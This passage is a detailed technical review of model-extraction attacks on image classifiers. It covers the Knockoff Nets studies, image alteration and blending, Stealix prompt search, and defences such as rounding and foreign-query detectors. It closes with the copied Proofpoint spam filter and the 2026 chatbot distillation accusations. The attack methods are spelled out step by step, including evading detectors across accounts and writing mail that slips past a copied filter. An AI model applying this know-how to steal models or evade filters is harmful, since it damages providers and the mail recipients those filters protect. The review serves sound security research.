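- Caltech-256: 256 kinds of everyday object, from about 23,300 training images.
- CUB-200: 200 bird species, from about 6,000 images, or 30 per species.
- Indoor scenes: 67 kinds of room and other interior, from about 14,300 images.
- Diabetic retinopathy: five grades of an eye disease, from about 34,100 retinal scans.

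For reference, one student was trained on the teacher's answers to the images the teacher itself was trained on, which is ordinary distillation without true labels. The other students each used 60,000 queries, with images drawn from a mixed pool of 2.2 million that included all four teachers' training sets, from ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, or from 550,000 photographs in OpenImages, a collection gathered from Flickr. The table gives each student's accuracy and, in brackets, that accuracy as a share of the teacher's.

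| Source of queries | Objects | Birds | Indoor scenes | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the teacher itself) | 78.8% | 76.5% | 74.9% | 58.1% |
| Teacher's training images | 82.6% (105%) | 70.3% (92%) | 74.4% (99%) | 54.3% (93%) |
| Mixed pool | 76.6% (97%) | 68.3% (89%) | 68.3% (91%) | 48.9% (84%) |
| ImageNet | 75.4% (96%) | 68.0% (89%) | 66.5% (89%) | 47.7% (82%) |
| OpenImages | 73.6% (93%) | 65.6% (86%) | 69.9% (93%) | 47.0% (81%) |

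Students trained only on their teachers' responses to images from ImageNet or OpenImages reached between 81% and 96% of their teachers' accuracy. The choice between the two collections made little difference, and Orekondy and colleagues concluded that any large and diverse set of images would work.

Using the wrong images lowers the student's accuracy and also increases the number of queries the attacker needs. On birds, ImageNet photographs produced a student only 2.3 points less accurate than the training images did, but the attacker needed 60,000 of them instead of 6,000. The mixed pool was hardly better than ImageNet because only about 160 of 60,000 photographs drawn at random from its 2.2 million would come from the bird teacher's training set.

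When a task has few classes, reporting a student's accuracy as a share of its teacher's makes the student look closer to the teacher than it is, because guessing alone gets many answers right. The retinal test set has 200 scans of each of five grades, so guessing scores 20%. The ImageNet student reached 82% of its teacher's accuracy, but only about 73% when counting just the accuracy above 20%.

The first two rows also offer a comparison of soft and true labels when the attacker has the whole training set. The teacher and student had the same images, network design and starting weights, but the teacher learned from true labels and the student from soft ones. The student scored 3.8 points higher than the teacher on everyday objects and between 0.5 and 6.2 points lower on the other three tasks. The comparison is rough because the two networks followed different training schedules, but it gives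 no sign of a consistent benefit from soft labels.

### How photographs of other things teach the task

The teacher's probabilities for photographs from another source can be useful to the student, though they often look like nonsense. ImageNet has no class for floppy disks, yet the object classifier gave one ImageNet photograph a probability of 0.46 of being a floppy disk, 0.18 of being an iPod and 0.06 of being a CD. These probabilities suggest something flat and squarish that looks a little like each of them. From thousands of such outputs, the student can learn which visual features the teacher associates with floppy disks. The student then recognised real floppy disks in the test set. When it missed one, it predicted "iPod" and ranked floppy disk second.

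Orekondy and colleagues split the teacher's classes into those with a counterpart in the attacker's collection and those without. Students did better on the first group but still scored above 70% on the second. Hinton and colleagues' student similarly learned to recognise threes from soft labels for other digits, though far fewer classes were missing in that experiment.

A class without a counterpart in the attacker's photographs can still have related images there. ImageNet shares 42% of the object classifier's classes, 15% of the indoor classes and only 1% of the bird species, but it contains many photographs of other birds. Those photographs may not distinguish one sparrow species from another, but they activate the features the teacher relies on. Retinal scans are the clearest test of unrelated queries, because neither ImageNet nor OpenImages contains anything similar, and the students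 fell furthest behind on them.

### Letting the answers guide the next query

An attacker who chooses images at random wastes money on irrelevant queries, such as photographs of dogs sent to a bird classifier. Orekondy and colleagues therefore designed an attack that learns which kinds of photograph are worth sending. This method needs labels for the attacker's own collection, such as ImageNet's class names, but they need not match the teacher's classes.

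The labels form a tree that runs from general to specific. The attacker starts at the root, picks one branch after another until reaching a label, and queries the teacher with photographs that carry it. At each fork, the attacker picks branch $z$ with probability

$$\pi_t(z)=\frac{e^{H_t(z)}}{\sum_{z'}e^{H_t(z')}},$$

where $H_t(z)$ is a score for how useful that branch has been so far. The teacher's answer produces a reward $r_t$. The attacker compares it with the recent average $\bar r_t$ and updates the score of the chosen branch $z_t$ and of each alternative $z'$:

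$$H_{t+1}(z_t)=H_t(z_t)+\alpha(r_t-\bar r_t)\big(1-\pi_t(z_t)\big)$$

$$H_{t+1}(z')=H_t(z')-\alpha(r_t-\bar r_t)\,\pi_t(z')$$

The step size $\alpha$ is 1 divided by the number of times the attacker has picked the branch. The paper prints a plus sign in the second update, presumably by mistake, since a plus would also reward the branches that the attacker passed over. Suppose the fork is between birds and vehicles, both scores are 0, and the first photographs of birds have a reward 0.3 above average. The score for birds rises to 0.15, the score for vehicles falls to −0.15, and the chance of picking birds next time rises from 50% to about 57%.

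Orekondy and colleagues tried three rewards, alone and in combination. The certainty reward is the gap between the teacher's two highest probabilities. The indoor classifier gave one ImageNet photograph 0.79 for casino and 0.03 for delicatessen, for a reward of 0.76, and gave another 0.18 for both casino and bar, for a reward of zero. The diversity reward favours classes that have been rare in the teacher's recent answers, so that the attacker doesn't keep collecting images of the same class. The third reward is the student's loss on the new image, which favours photographs on which the student's predictions still differ from the teacher's.

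The certainty reward favors photographs that the teacher classifies confidently. When images come from another source, the teacher's uncertainty often just means that a photograph is irrelevant, and rewarding uncertainty gave worse results. People choosing images for human annotators normally do the opposite and pick those a model is least sure about, because their labels are the most informative.

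The table gives the change in accuracy compared with 60,000 random queries, in percentage points.

| Source of queries | Objects | Birds | Indoor scenes | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed pool | +6.1 | +6.4 | +8.0 | −0.6 |
| ImageNet | +0.8 | +1.7 | +3.4 | −3.1 |
| OpenImages | +0.6 | +4.5 | +0.3 | +0.7 |

Orekondy and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent and as large as 4.5%, but these results include larger gains and two losses. With the mixed pool, the adaptive attacker needed 10,000 queries to train a bird student as good as the one the random attacker trained with 60,000. It needed fewer because it soon found the teacher's own training images and queried those first, moving on to related pictures such as ostriches only when they ran out. For an attacker whose collection contains no training images, careful selection improved the student by about a point on average.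 Selection failed on retinal scans because that teacher was confident about every image, so its confidence couldn't guide the choice.

### Rounding, truncation and hard labels

Orekondy and colleagues tested how much the attack depends on the non-target probabilities by having the object classifier return less and less of its soft label for ImageNet photographs.

| What the teacher returns | Student's accuracy as a share of that with full probabilities |
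|---|---|
| Probabilities rounded to two decimals | 99% |
| Five highest probabilities | 96% |
| Two highest probabilities | 91% |
| Hard label | 76% to 84%, depending on the query budget |

Without the probabilities, the student lost between a sixth and a quarter of its accuracy. For a student at around 75%, that is 12 to 18 points, compared with the roughly 4 points that Shafran and colleagues measured for an attacker holding a little of the training set. Most of the benefit of the probabilities comes from the few largest, as in Jagielski and colleagues' ImageNet experiment with the five highest.

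Rounding the probabilities barely weakened the attack, although it would erase most of the soft label for a typical CIFAR-10 test image. When photographs differ from its training data, a teacher spreads probability over several classes, with values such as 0.46, 0.18 and 0.06 that remain after rounding to two decimals. An owner who rounds answers as a defence therefore removes information from customers who send ordinary inputs and leaves most of it for an attacker who sends unusual ones.

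Orekondy and colleagues conclude that making the classifier's answers less detailed has minimal effect on the attack. This is true when the probabilities are rounded, but it understates the effect of returning only the predicted label.

### A commercial face service for 30 dollars

Orekondy and colleagues also attacked a commercial service that returns facial characteristics with a confidence for each. Like several other image services, it charged one to two dollars per thousand queries. It returned nothing for photographs without a face, so the attacker had to use faces, either from CelebA, a set of 220,000 portraits, or from 98,000 faces cropped out of OpenImages.

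The students reached 76% to 82% of the service's accuracy, for about 30 dollars in query fees. Training on the more varied OpenImages faces gave 82% on both test sets. A ResNet-101 student did no better than a ResNet-34, although larger students had copied the object classifier better.

This result is weaker evidence than it sounds. The attacker knew what the classes meant and had data for the right task, which is easier than working with unrelated images. Orekondy and colleagues had no access to the service's test data, so they built the two test sets of about 5,000 images from the service's own answers, which they then screened by hand. The scores therefore mix accuracy with fidelity, and a student that shared the service's less obvious mistakes would have scored higher for it. The 30 dollars leaves out the cost of computation and labour, but it does show that query fees were no obstacle.

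### The re-examination by Atli and colleagues

In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) asked whether the attack threatens realistic systems. They repeated it with 100,000 ImageNet photographs on three of the original tasks and added two more, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. They then separately compared students given full probabilities with students given hard labels.

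| Teacher (number of classes) | Teacher's accuracy | Student, main experiment | Student, later comparison, probabilities | Student, later comparison, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (256) | 74.6% | 72.2% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Birds (200) | 77.2% | 70.9% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs (43) | 98.1% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 94.6% | 88.2% | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Retinal scans (5) | 71.1% | 53.5% | 59.3% | 54.7% |

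The main experiment confirmed the original results for objects and birds. The retina student reached only 75% of its teacher's accuracy, compared with 82% in the original. Atli and colleagues attributed this gap to the original teacher and theirs labelling the transfer sets differently.

Hard labels hurt much more than in the original paper. The bird student lost 37 points and the object student 27. Atli and colleagues link the loss to the number of classes. A hard label gives direct information about only one species, while a soft label relates the image to all 200. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the traffic-sign student, with 43 classes, lost less than a point, and the CIFAR-10 student, with ten, lost 17.5.

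On CIFAR-10, the student trained on full probabilities scored 88.2% in the main experiment but 71.1% in the comparison with hard labels, and Atli and colleagues don't explain the difference. The hard-label student scored 53.6%, so the like-for-like gap is 17.5 points, about half the gap from the 88.2% figure. The unexplained difference between the two supposedly similar full-probability students is also about 17 points, so the CIFAR-10 result needs care. The losses for objects and birds are large enough to remain convincing despite this discrepancy.

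In the original Knockoff Nets tests, the five highest of 256 probabilities preserved 96% of the student's accuracy. Atli and colleagues expected commercial services to be harder targets because, at the time, Clarifai returned ten classes per image and Google Cloud Vision up to twenty, out of more than ten thousand. Their experiments don't show this, since they compared full soft labels only with the single top class. It is still unknown whether ten classes out of ten thousand would preserve as much accuracy.

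### Pretrained teachers and narrow queries

Atli and colleagues list a mismatch between the designs of teacher and student among the attack's weaknesses, but their measurements suggest a different cause. Replacing the ResNet-34 student with a pretrained VGG-16, a quite different network, lowered accuracy by about 5 points on traffic signs and on CIFAR-10. The attack did much worse when they replaced the teacher with a small network trained from scratch. The ResNet-34 student then reached 54.5% on traffic signs, compared with the teacher's 91.5%, and 61.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.5%. VGG-16 students did slightly better than ResNet-34 students against these teachers, so a mismatch in design does not explain the low accuracy.

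One explanation is that a teacher that started from ImageNet weights still gives meaningful outputs for ImageNet photographs, while a network trained only on traffic signs does not. Another is that the student can match the teacher more easily when both start with similar features. The small teachers also differed in size and training method, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

Other evidence suggests that the teacher's starting weights matter mainly when the queries are unrelated to its training images. In the CINIC-10 experiments by Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, the queries showed the same ten classes as the teacher's training images. With 5,000 hard labels, students reached 86% to 88% of their teachers' accuracy whether or not the teacher had started from ImageNet weights. If that pattern is general, the success of *Knockoff Nets* with unrelated photographs depended on a favourable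 choice of teachers, since all four had learned from the same ImageNet photographs that the attacker later sent them. That choice was not unrealistic, because many real image classifiers also start from public weights, but an owner who trains from scratch may be considerably safer than the paper's main results suggest.

The variety of the queries also matters. When Atli and colleagues attacked the other four teachers with retinal scans, the students' accuracy ranged from 3.9% to 41.9%. Even ImageNet covered some classes poorly. The CIFAR-10 teacher classified few ImageNet photographs as "deer" or "horse", and the student fell 11 and 17 points behind the teacher on those classes, compared with 2 to 7 points on most of the others.

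### Spotting foreign queries

Atli and colleagues built a detector that looks for queries unlike the teacher's training data, such as photographs of refrigerators sent to a bird classifier. It sits in front of the teacher and labels each query as similar to the training data or foreign to it. They took a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet, froze its weights and replaced the last layer with a two-class classifier. They trained that layer on the teacher's training images and 90,000 ImageNet photographs. They tested the detector with new ImageNet photographs as the attack and the teacher's test images as legitimate queries.

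| Teacher | Attack queries flagged | Honest queries wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 99% | 1% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 4% |
| Birds | 93% | 7% |
| Objects | 63% | 44% |

The results were nearly the same when the attacker used OpenImages, which was not in the detector's training data. Because the detector evaluates each query separately, an attacker gains nothing by spreading queries over many accounts. On birds, the detector also did much better than three existing methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs, which flagged between 19% and 54% of the attack queries at the same false alarm rate.

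Detection failed on everyday objects, the task on which the attack worked best, because the teacher's task and the attacker's collection have so much in common.

Even good detection rates may be hard to use. Suppose one query in a hundred to the bird classifier comes from an attacker. Of every 10,000 queries, the detector would flag 93 of the attacker's 100 and about 693 of the 9,900 honest ones, so nearly nine in ten flagged queries would come from honest customers. An owner could instead respond to the total number of flags on an account, but then the attacker would again benefit from spreading queries over many accounts. The test also assumes that honest customers send only images resembling the training set, but real customers send other images too.

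An attacker with in-distribution data sends no foreign inputs for the detector to find, so Atli and colleagues expect the detector to do no better than a coin toss. They regard this as a limit on every method that looks for foreign inputs. They also think it unrealistic to assume that attackers lack in-distribution data, given public datasets, search engines and companies that sell data. Charging in advance for more than 100,000 queries would make it expensive to use many accounts, but it would also shut out poorer customers. They conclude that a capable attacker can copy a complex classifier without being noticed, and recommend more work on watermarks, which would let an owner recognise a stolen copy afterwards.

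Orekondy and colleagues' attacker uses photographs from another source, which are free and plentiful, but the attack takes more queries, depends heavily on the soft labels and is easier to detect. The attacker whom Atli and colleagues fear most has photographs of the kind the classifier was built for. These take effort to collect, but they make the attacker more successful and harder to distinguish from a customer.

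### Why published attacks are hard to compare

In the experiments above, the same attack on the same retinal data produced students with 82%, 75% and 83% of their teachers' accuracy. Comparisons between different attacks are even less reliable. Oliynyk and colleagues found that few of the 47 papers on copying image classifiers state what the attacker knows, and that some of those that do then test a different attacker from the one they describe. No single measure of success appears in all the papers.

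One proposed scheme compares attacks only when the attackers have the same knowledge. It combines four kinds of data (original, related, unrelated or none), three kinds of output (hard labels, probabilities, or explanations and gradients), and a student whose design either matches the teacher's or doesn't. That gives 24 situations. The most studied, with unrelated data, hard labels and a different design, has at most 11 papers, and a quarter of the situations have none. There are therefore often few earlier attacks to compare a new one with fairly.

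Papers are especially inconsistent in how they measure a copy's usefulness for fooling the original classifier. In the 12 papers that report this, the largest change allowed to an image ranges from 0.01 to 0.9. Larger changes generally fool the original classifier more easily, so the scores may reflect the chosen limit more than the quality of the copy.

The scheme is a clear improvement on ranking attacks by accuracy alone, but its categories are broad. It classifies a paper as using unrelated data if more than half of the images are unrelated, so ImageNet queries to the object classifier, which share 42% of its classes, count the same as ImageNet queries to the retina classifier, which share none. It also omits whether the student started from pretrained weights and which weights the teacher started from. The teacher's starting weights may explain much of the attack's collapse in Atli and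 colleagues' experiments.

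## An attacker with a handful of real examples

An attacker who holds only a few dozen suitable inputs has to turn them into thousands of queries. Researchers have done this by altering each real image, blending pairs of images, and using the images to steer a public image generator.

### Altering single images

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, wanted to fool a remote classifier rather than obtain a copy of it. They planned to train a student, find alterations to images that changed the student's answer, and send the altered images to the teacher. The teacher was a digit classifier that MetaMind, an online machine-learning service, had trained for them on 50,000 MNIST images. It was 94.97% accurate and returned only hard labels.

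They tried two small sets of real images, or seeds. One contained 150 MNIST test images, and the other contained 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad, ten per class. They trained a student on the teacher's labels for the seeds, then made one new image from each. If the teacher put image $x$ in class $c$, and $F_c(x)$ is the student's probability for that class, the new image is

$$x' = x+\lambda\,\operatorname{sgn}\!\left(\frac{\partial F_c(x)}{\partial x}\right).$$

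The derivative for each pixel shows how brightening it changes the student's probability. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change, so every pixel moves by the same amount $\lambda$, which was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A pixel at 0.4 becomes 0.5 if brightening it raises the probability and 0.3 if brightening lowers it. The calculation needs no queries because it uses only the student.

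The teacher then labels the new images, the attacker retrains the student on everything labelled so far, and the process repeats. The attacker queries in directions where the student's output changes quickly, to learn whether the teacher's output changes there too. Each round doubles the set, so six rounds turn 100 seeds into 6,400 images and 150 seeds into 9,600. The table gives the student's accuracy.

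| Rounds of alteration | 150 MNIST seeds | 100 trackpad seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.86% | 18.70% |
| 2 | 65.38% | 29.79% |
| 4 | 80.36% | 40.64% |
| 6 | 81.20% | 67.00% |

Even 81.20% is low for MNIST. The small network that Stanton and colleagues trained on just 200 digits was about 85% accurate. The queries may have contributed less than they appear to in the table. The students made only ten passes through the data in each round, which is very little training with 150 images, so part of the later improvement may come from more training steps. Training a student for longer on the 150 seeds alone would have shown whether it did.

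The student's low accuracy mattered less for fooling the teacher. Papernot and colleagues altered MNIST test images to mislead the student, moving each pixel by 0.3, and the teacher misclassified 84.24% of the images made with the first student and 78.72% of those made with the second. On traffic signs, a student with 60.12% accuracy was at least as useful for this as students with 71.42%. The attacker needs to know where the teacher's answer switches from one class to another (its decision boundary), and a hard label shows which side an image is on. The size of the alterations may also explain some of the success, because the teacher classified more of the images as 4s and 8s as the alterations grew.

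Doubling the set every round soon requires a large number of queries. Papernot and colleagues also tried altering only a random sample of $\kappa$ images per round after the first $\sigma$ rounds. With $n$ seeds and $\rho$ rounds, this needs $n\,2^{\sigma}+\kappa(\rho-\sigma)$ queries. For example, 100 seeds, three doubling rounds and three rounds of 400 images take 2,000 queries, while doubling in all six rounds would take 6,400. They report no significant loss of accuracy, and *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) uses the same method.

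Later results with this kind of augmentation are mixed. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) trained an MNIST student to about 96% accuracy, but used 64,000 queries, more than the number of images in the MNIST training set. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) got less accurate copies by augmenting 150 seeds than by using 50,000 surrogate images. It also found that a CIFAR-10 teacher was much less confident about the altered images than about ordinary test images. Altering a genuine photograph this way can therefore turn it into the kind of foreign query that a detector is designed to catch.

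### Blending pairs of images

Altered copies of one photograph stay fairly close to it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks Are More Productive Teachers Than Human Raters*, instead explored the space between photographs by blending them in pairs:

$$\hat x_{ij}(\lambda)=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j.$$

If a pixel has the value 0.9 in a photograph of a cat and 0.2 in one of a truck, a blend with $\lambda=0.6$ gives it the value 0.62. MixMatch would blend the labels in the same proportions, giving 0.6 cat and 0.4 truck. Wang and colleagues instead label the blend with the teacher's output, which can be quite different. On Places365, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, the teacher classified one blend of a hockey arena and a golf course as a baseball field. The attacker learned something about a class that neither photograph belonged to. Human annotators can't replace the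 teacher here, because they would find most blends impossible to label.

A thousand photographs make 499,500 pairs, each with many possible blends, which is far too many to query. The attacker therefore runs the current student on the blends and gives each pair the score

$$C(x_i,x_j)=\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{y}\;P_S\big(y\mid \hat x_{ij}(\lambda)\big),$$

where $P_S$ is the student's probability. Suppose the student's top probability for the cat and truck is 0.80 at $\lambda=0.7$, 0.45 at $\lambda=0.5$ and 0.75 at $\lambda=0.3$. The pair's score is 0.45, and its candidate is the even blend. If the best candidate from a dog and a ship scores 0.60, the cat and truck go to the teacher first, because the student is less sure about them. The student then trains on the teacher's soft labels.

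The attacker chose near-duplicates and did worse than with random blends unless limited to one blend per pair of photographs. With that limit, 80,000 chosen blends of 500 CIFAR-10 photographs worked about as well as 160,000 random ones.

The table gives the student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 for different numbers of real photographs, which the teacher labelled. The teacher's own accuracy was 93.31%.

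| Blends queried | 500 real | 2,000 real | 8,000 real | 16,000 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.72% | 68.09% | 83.61% | 86.89% |
| 10,000 | 73.60% | 81.27% | 86.56% | 88.79% |
| 40,000 | 82.28% | 86.06% | 89.00% | 90.49% |
| 160,000 | 86.56% | 89.42% | 90.87% | 91.51% |

With 160,000 blends, 500 photographs produced almost the same accuracy as 16,000 photographs without blends. Since 500 photographs make only 124,750 distinct pairs, that run must have used some pairs more than once. The attacker avoids collecting 15,500 photographs but sends about 144,500 more queries. At an illustrative price of a tenth of a cent per query, the extra queries cost about \$145, so blending saves money if finding a suitable photograph costs more than about a cent.

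Wang and colleagues did not include a student trained on the same blends with blended true labels and no teacher, so these figures don't separate the teacher's contribution from the benefit of blending. The gap between 44.72% and 86.56% is probably too large for blending alone to explain, but blending could explain some of it.

### Searching a public image generator

Blending and altering can only rearrange detail that the attacker's images already contain, but a public image generator can add new detail because it has learned from a large collection of pictures. *Stealix* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used Stable Diffusion, a freely available model that generates pictures from written prompts. The attacker has one real image per class, doesn't use the class names, and can send 500 queries per class. The teacher returns only hard labels.

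The attacker has to find prompts that make the generator draw what the teacher would put in each class. The search repeats three steps:

1. Start from a random prompt and adjust it to match a set of up to three images. One is the real image, one is a generated image that the teacher put in the intended class, and one is a generated image that it put elsewhere. A second public model measures the similarity $s$ between prompt and image. The loss is $1-s$ for images in the intended class and $\max(0,s)$ for the rejected one, so the prompt moves towards the former and away from the latter.
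2. Draw ten images from the prompt and query the teacher. The prompt's score is the share that the teacher puts in the intended class.
3. Keep the image set behind the best prompt, and build new sets by swapping images between high-scoring ones, with some random replacements.

In one case, the real image for the class "person" also showed a large dog. The first prompt produced images of dogs and scored 0. With one of those images as the rejected image, the next prompt shown produced images of people and scored 1. Once the attacker has used all the queries, the student trains on every generated image with the teacher's labels.

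Zhuang and colleagues tested the attack on satellite images of land use (EuroSAT), photographs labelled by their largest object (PASCAL), CIFAR-10, and images of ten object classes in six visual styles (DomainNet). The table gives the accuracies.

| Source of the queries | EuroSAT | PASCAL | CIFAR-10 | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the teacher itself) | 98.2% | 82.7% | 93.8% | 83.9% |
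| Teacher's training images | 95.6% | 34.6% | 76.7% | 74.6% |
| Surrogate images, as in *Knockoff Nets* | 40.1% | 22.3% | 24.4% | 39.3% |
| Generator, using one real image and the class name | 51.2% | 24.0% | 27.4% | 31.9% |
| *Stealix* | 65.9% | 40.0% | 49.6% | 48.4% |

*Stealix* beat the surrogate attack by 9 to 26 points, but the surrogate images were poorly chosen. The original attack worked because its image collections were large and varied, whereas here the attacker sent satellite images to the CIFAR-10 teacher and CIFAR-10 photographs to the other three. A better comparison is with the hard-label student of Atli and colleagues, which reached 53.6% on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 ImageNet photographs. *Stealix* came within 4 points of that with 5,000 queries, although the teachers and students differed, so its advantage is mainly that it needs fewer queries. On PASCAL it even beat an attack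 that used the teacher's own training images, because there are only about 73 of those per class.

Zhuang and colleagues also measured how much the teacher's labels help, using a simpler generator attack that imitates the real image without searching for better prompts. They trained one student on generated images labeled by the teacher. They trained another without querying the teacher, on the same kind of images, giving each the class of the real image it imitated. The teacher's labels raised accuracy from 29.9% to 59.0% on EuroSAT and by 6 to 11 points on the other three datasets. Generated images often don't show what the attacker intended, so even a hard label from the teacher corrects many errors.

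The attack also worked on a real classifier for sexual content whose training data is not public. The student reached 73.0% accuracy on 200 images, compared with the teacher's 92.0%. Zhuang and colleagues describe this as effectively replicating the teacher, but that overstates the result, since guessing scores 50% on a two-class task.

### What the real images contribute

Papernot and colleagues' attack only adds patterns to its seed images, so the seeds had to include every class and supply all the realistic detail. Their quality therefore mattered. The student trained from trackpad digits was 14 percentage points less accurate than the one trained from MNIST digits, though there were also a third fewer trackpad digits.

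Blending depends much less on having examples from every class. Wang and colleagues replaced their 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with 2,000 from CIFAR-100, none of which belonged to a CIFAR-10 class.

| Blends queried | CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-100 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 81.27% | 64.10% |
| 20,000 | 84.19% | 71.39% |
| 40,000 | 86.06% | 77.89% |
| 80,000 | 87.89% | 83.03% |

The paper calls the final results about the same, although they differ by 5 points. The gap had been 17 points at 10,000 blends, so having examples of the right classes mostly reduced the number of queries needed. The CIFAR-100 photographs had the right kind of detail because they come from the same pool of small web images, so the experiment doesn't show that blends of completely unrelated pictures would work.

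In *Stealix*, the search for a prompt starts from the real image, and the generator supplies the detail. Naming the class in the prompt works less well. For comparison, Zhuang and colleagues had a language model that could see the real image write the prompts. The teacher put only 8.8% of the images generated from "an aerial view of a residential area" in the residential class, compared with 71.0% for the prompt that *Stealix* found. The prompts from *Stealix* often make little sense to a human reader, but over all ten EuroSAT classes they gave a student with 65.9% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for the language model's prompts.

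A starting point helps only if the generator can produce images of the subject. On retinal scans, which Stable Diffusion struggled to produce, *Stealix* reached 58.0% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for surrogate photographs. On images of tumour tissue, it reached 62.2%, compared with 50% for guessing and 91.2% for the teacher.

Other attacks use a generator with no real images. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) relies on prompts that the attacker provides. Thesia and Suthar search the generator's internal space for images that the teacher is uncertain about. Hong (2026), in *Multi-Source Knowledge Distillation for Robust and Efficient Machine Learning*, uses feedback from the student to adjust the random noise that the generator starts from. Attackers can therefore do without real images, but a real image is an easy way to learn what a class looks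 like when they can't describe it.

### Soft labels when real data is scarce

Soft labels greatly helped students that held a tenth of CIFAR-100, but there is only weak direct evidence that they help an attacker with a handful of images even more. Wang and colleagues report that soft labels gave "slightly better results" than hard ones, but give no figures. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the attack with altered seeds against a defence that distorts the probabilities but never changes the top class. An attacker who ignored the distorted probabilities and trained on hard labels got copies only marginally less accurate than those from an undefended teacher.

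This is probably because extra queries can replace soft labels. In a series of images that blend a cat into a truck, hard labels for ten of the images show roughly where the teacher switches from one class to the other, while a single soft label near the middle indicates how close the switch is. An attacker who can make 160,000 queries can find the boundary with either kind of label.

With only 500 queries per class, soft labels should help more, and Zhuang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They trained students on the same generated images with hard labels and with soft labels, and the soft labels gave higher accuracy on all four datasets. They conclude that returning only hard labels slows the attack by raising the number of queries it needs, but doesn't prevent it.

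The probabilities matter far more to an attacker with no real images and no ready-made generator. Zhuang and colleagues reran the attack by Truong and colleagues, which trains its own generator from scratch, with 20 million queries to a CIFAR-10 teacher. The student reached 87.4% accuracy with soft labels. Accuracy fell to 76.4% when they rounded the pixel values to those of ordinary image files, and to 23.7% when the teacher also returned only hard labels. The attack improves its generator by measuring how the teacher's probabilities respond to tiny changes in an image, and such changes rarely alter the top class. *Stealix* can guide its search with hard labels alone because its generator already produces realistic images and the real image gives the search a target.

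## Systems in service: a mail filter copied in 2019 and the chatbot campaigns of 2026

Researchers themselves trained most of the teachers in the experiments above, so they could check each copy against its original. The provider of a commercial system decides how much of each answer customers see, and can change the system while somebody is copying it.

### The Proofpoint mail filter

Proofpoint Email Protection filters incoming mail for companies. In 2019 it wrote its classifier's scores into each message's header, the block of technical data that mail programs normally hide. Researchers at the firm Silent Break Security copied this filter in what PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* lists as an exercise. They presented the work that year at DerbyCon, a security conference, according to the vulnerability database AVID (2023).

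According to the case study in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the researchers sent many e-mails through the filter and collected the scores from the headers. Each message had several scores, so they used correlations to find the one that best reflected the filter's overall judgement. That score, called "mlxlogscore", generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer mail. They then trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in a message, without using their order.

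For a classifier that only separates spam from other mail, one number can be a complete soft label, because the second probability is 1 minus the first. It isn't clear whether mlxlogscore was a rescaled probability, but it was certainly more informative than a verdict of "spam" or "not spam", which conveys at most one bit of information. A score with 999 possible values can convey almost ten bits. Neither the case study nor the vulnerability record gives the copy's accuracy or fidelity, or mentions a second copy trained on verdicts alone. The case therefore shows that scores from a live system can be enough to train a useful copy, but not how much worse the copy would have been without them.

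The researchers studied the copy offline to learn what influenced the score, then wrote malicious e-mails that the real filter scored favourably. The US government's National Vulnerability Database added the flaw in March 2020 (*CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, 2020).

Proofpoint, in *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), did not deny that an outsider could model the score, but argued that it mattered little. The score was an intermediate value in its MLX spam engine, and the product did not use it directly to block mail. The engine played no part in detecting viruses or malware. Most customers also ran a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or low severity. It advised customers to refuse mail for non-existent recipients, because their servers might otherwise return such messages to the sender with the scores attached.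 Customers could also remove the score header without affecting the filtering.

According to the case study, the attack bypassed the real system, so Proofpoint's rating may be somewhat generous. But Proofpoint makes a good point about updates. It changed its spam rules every five minutes, and a copy of a classifier goes out of date when the original keeps changing. An attacker would have to keep collecting scores, which isn't necessary with the fixed networks in research papers.

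### What commercial classifiers return

Many classification services return scores as part of the product, as did the face service that Orekondy and colleagues copied for about 30 dollars. The amount of detail varies. According to Amazon's 2025 documentation, its text-analysis service, Comprehend, gave a score for each of four sentiments (positive, negative, neutral and mixed), which is a full soft label. Google's Cloud Vision returned a list of labels for each photograph, ten by default, with a score for each. Amazon's image service, Rekognition, also returned scored labels, but left out those below 55% confidence unless the customer chose another threshold. Google's detector for explicit images returned one of five ratings, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", instead of a numerical score.

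One photograph can show a dog, a beach and a sunset, so the scores from the two image-labelling services, unlike the soft labels discussed so far, need not add up to 1. A copier can treat each score $p$ as the probability of a yes to a separate yes-or-no question, with the logit $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and train the student on all of them together. A bigger problem is that the service leaves out labels that score below a threshold. A 55% threshold hides most of the weaker resemblances between classes, but a customer who can lower it can recover many of them.

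### The accusations of 2026

Chatbots are a more valuable target than image classifiers, and in 2026 American companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of copying them on a large scale. The claims are unproven, and most of the evidence comes from the accusers.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its chatbot, Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each.

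| Company | Alleged exchanges | What Anthropic believes it was after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, replacements for politically sensitive answers |

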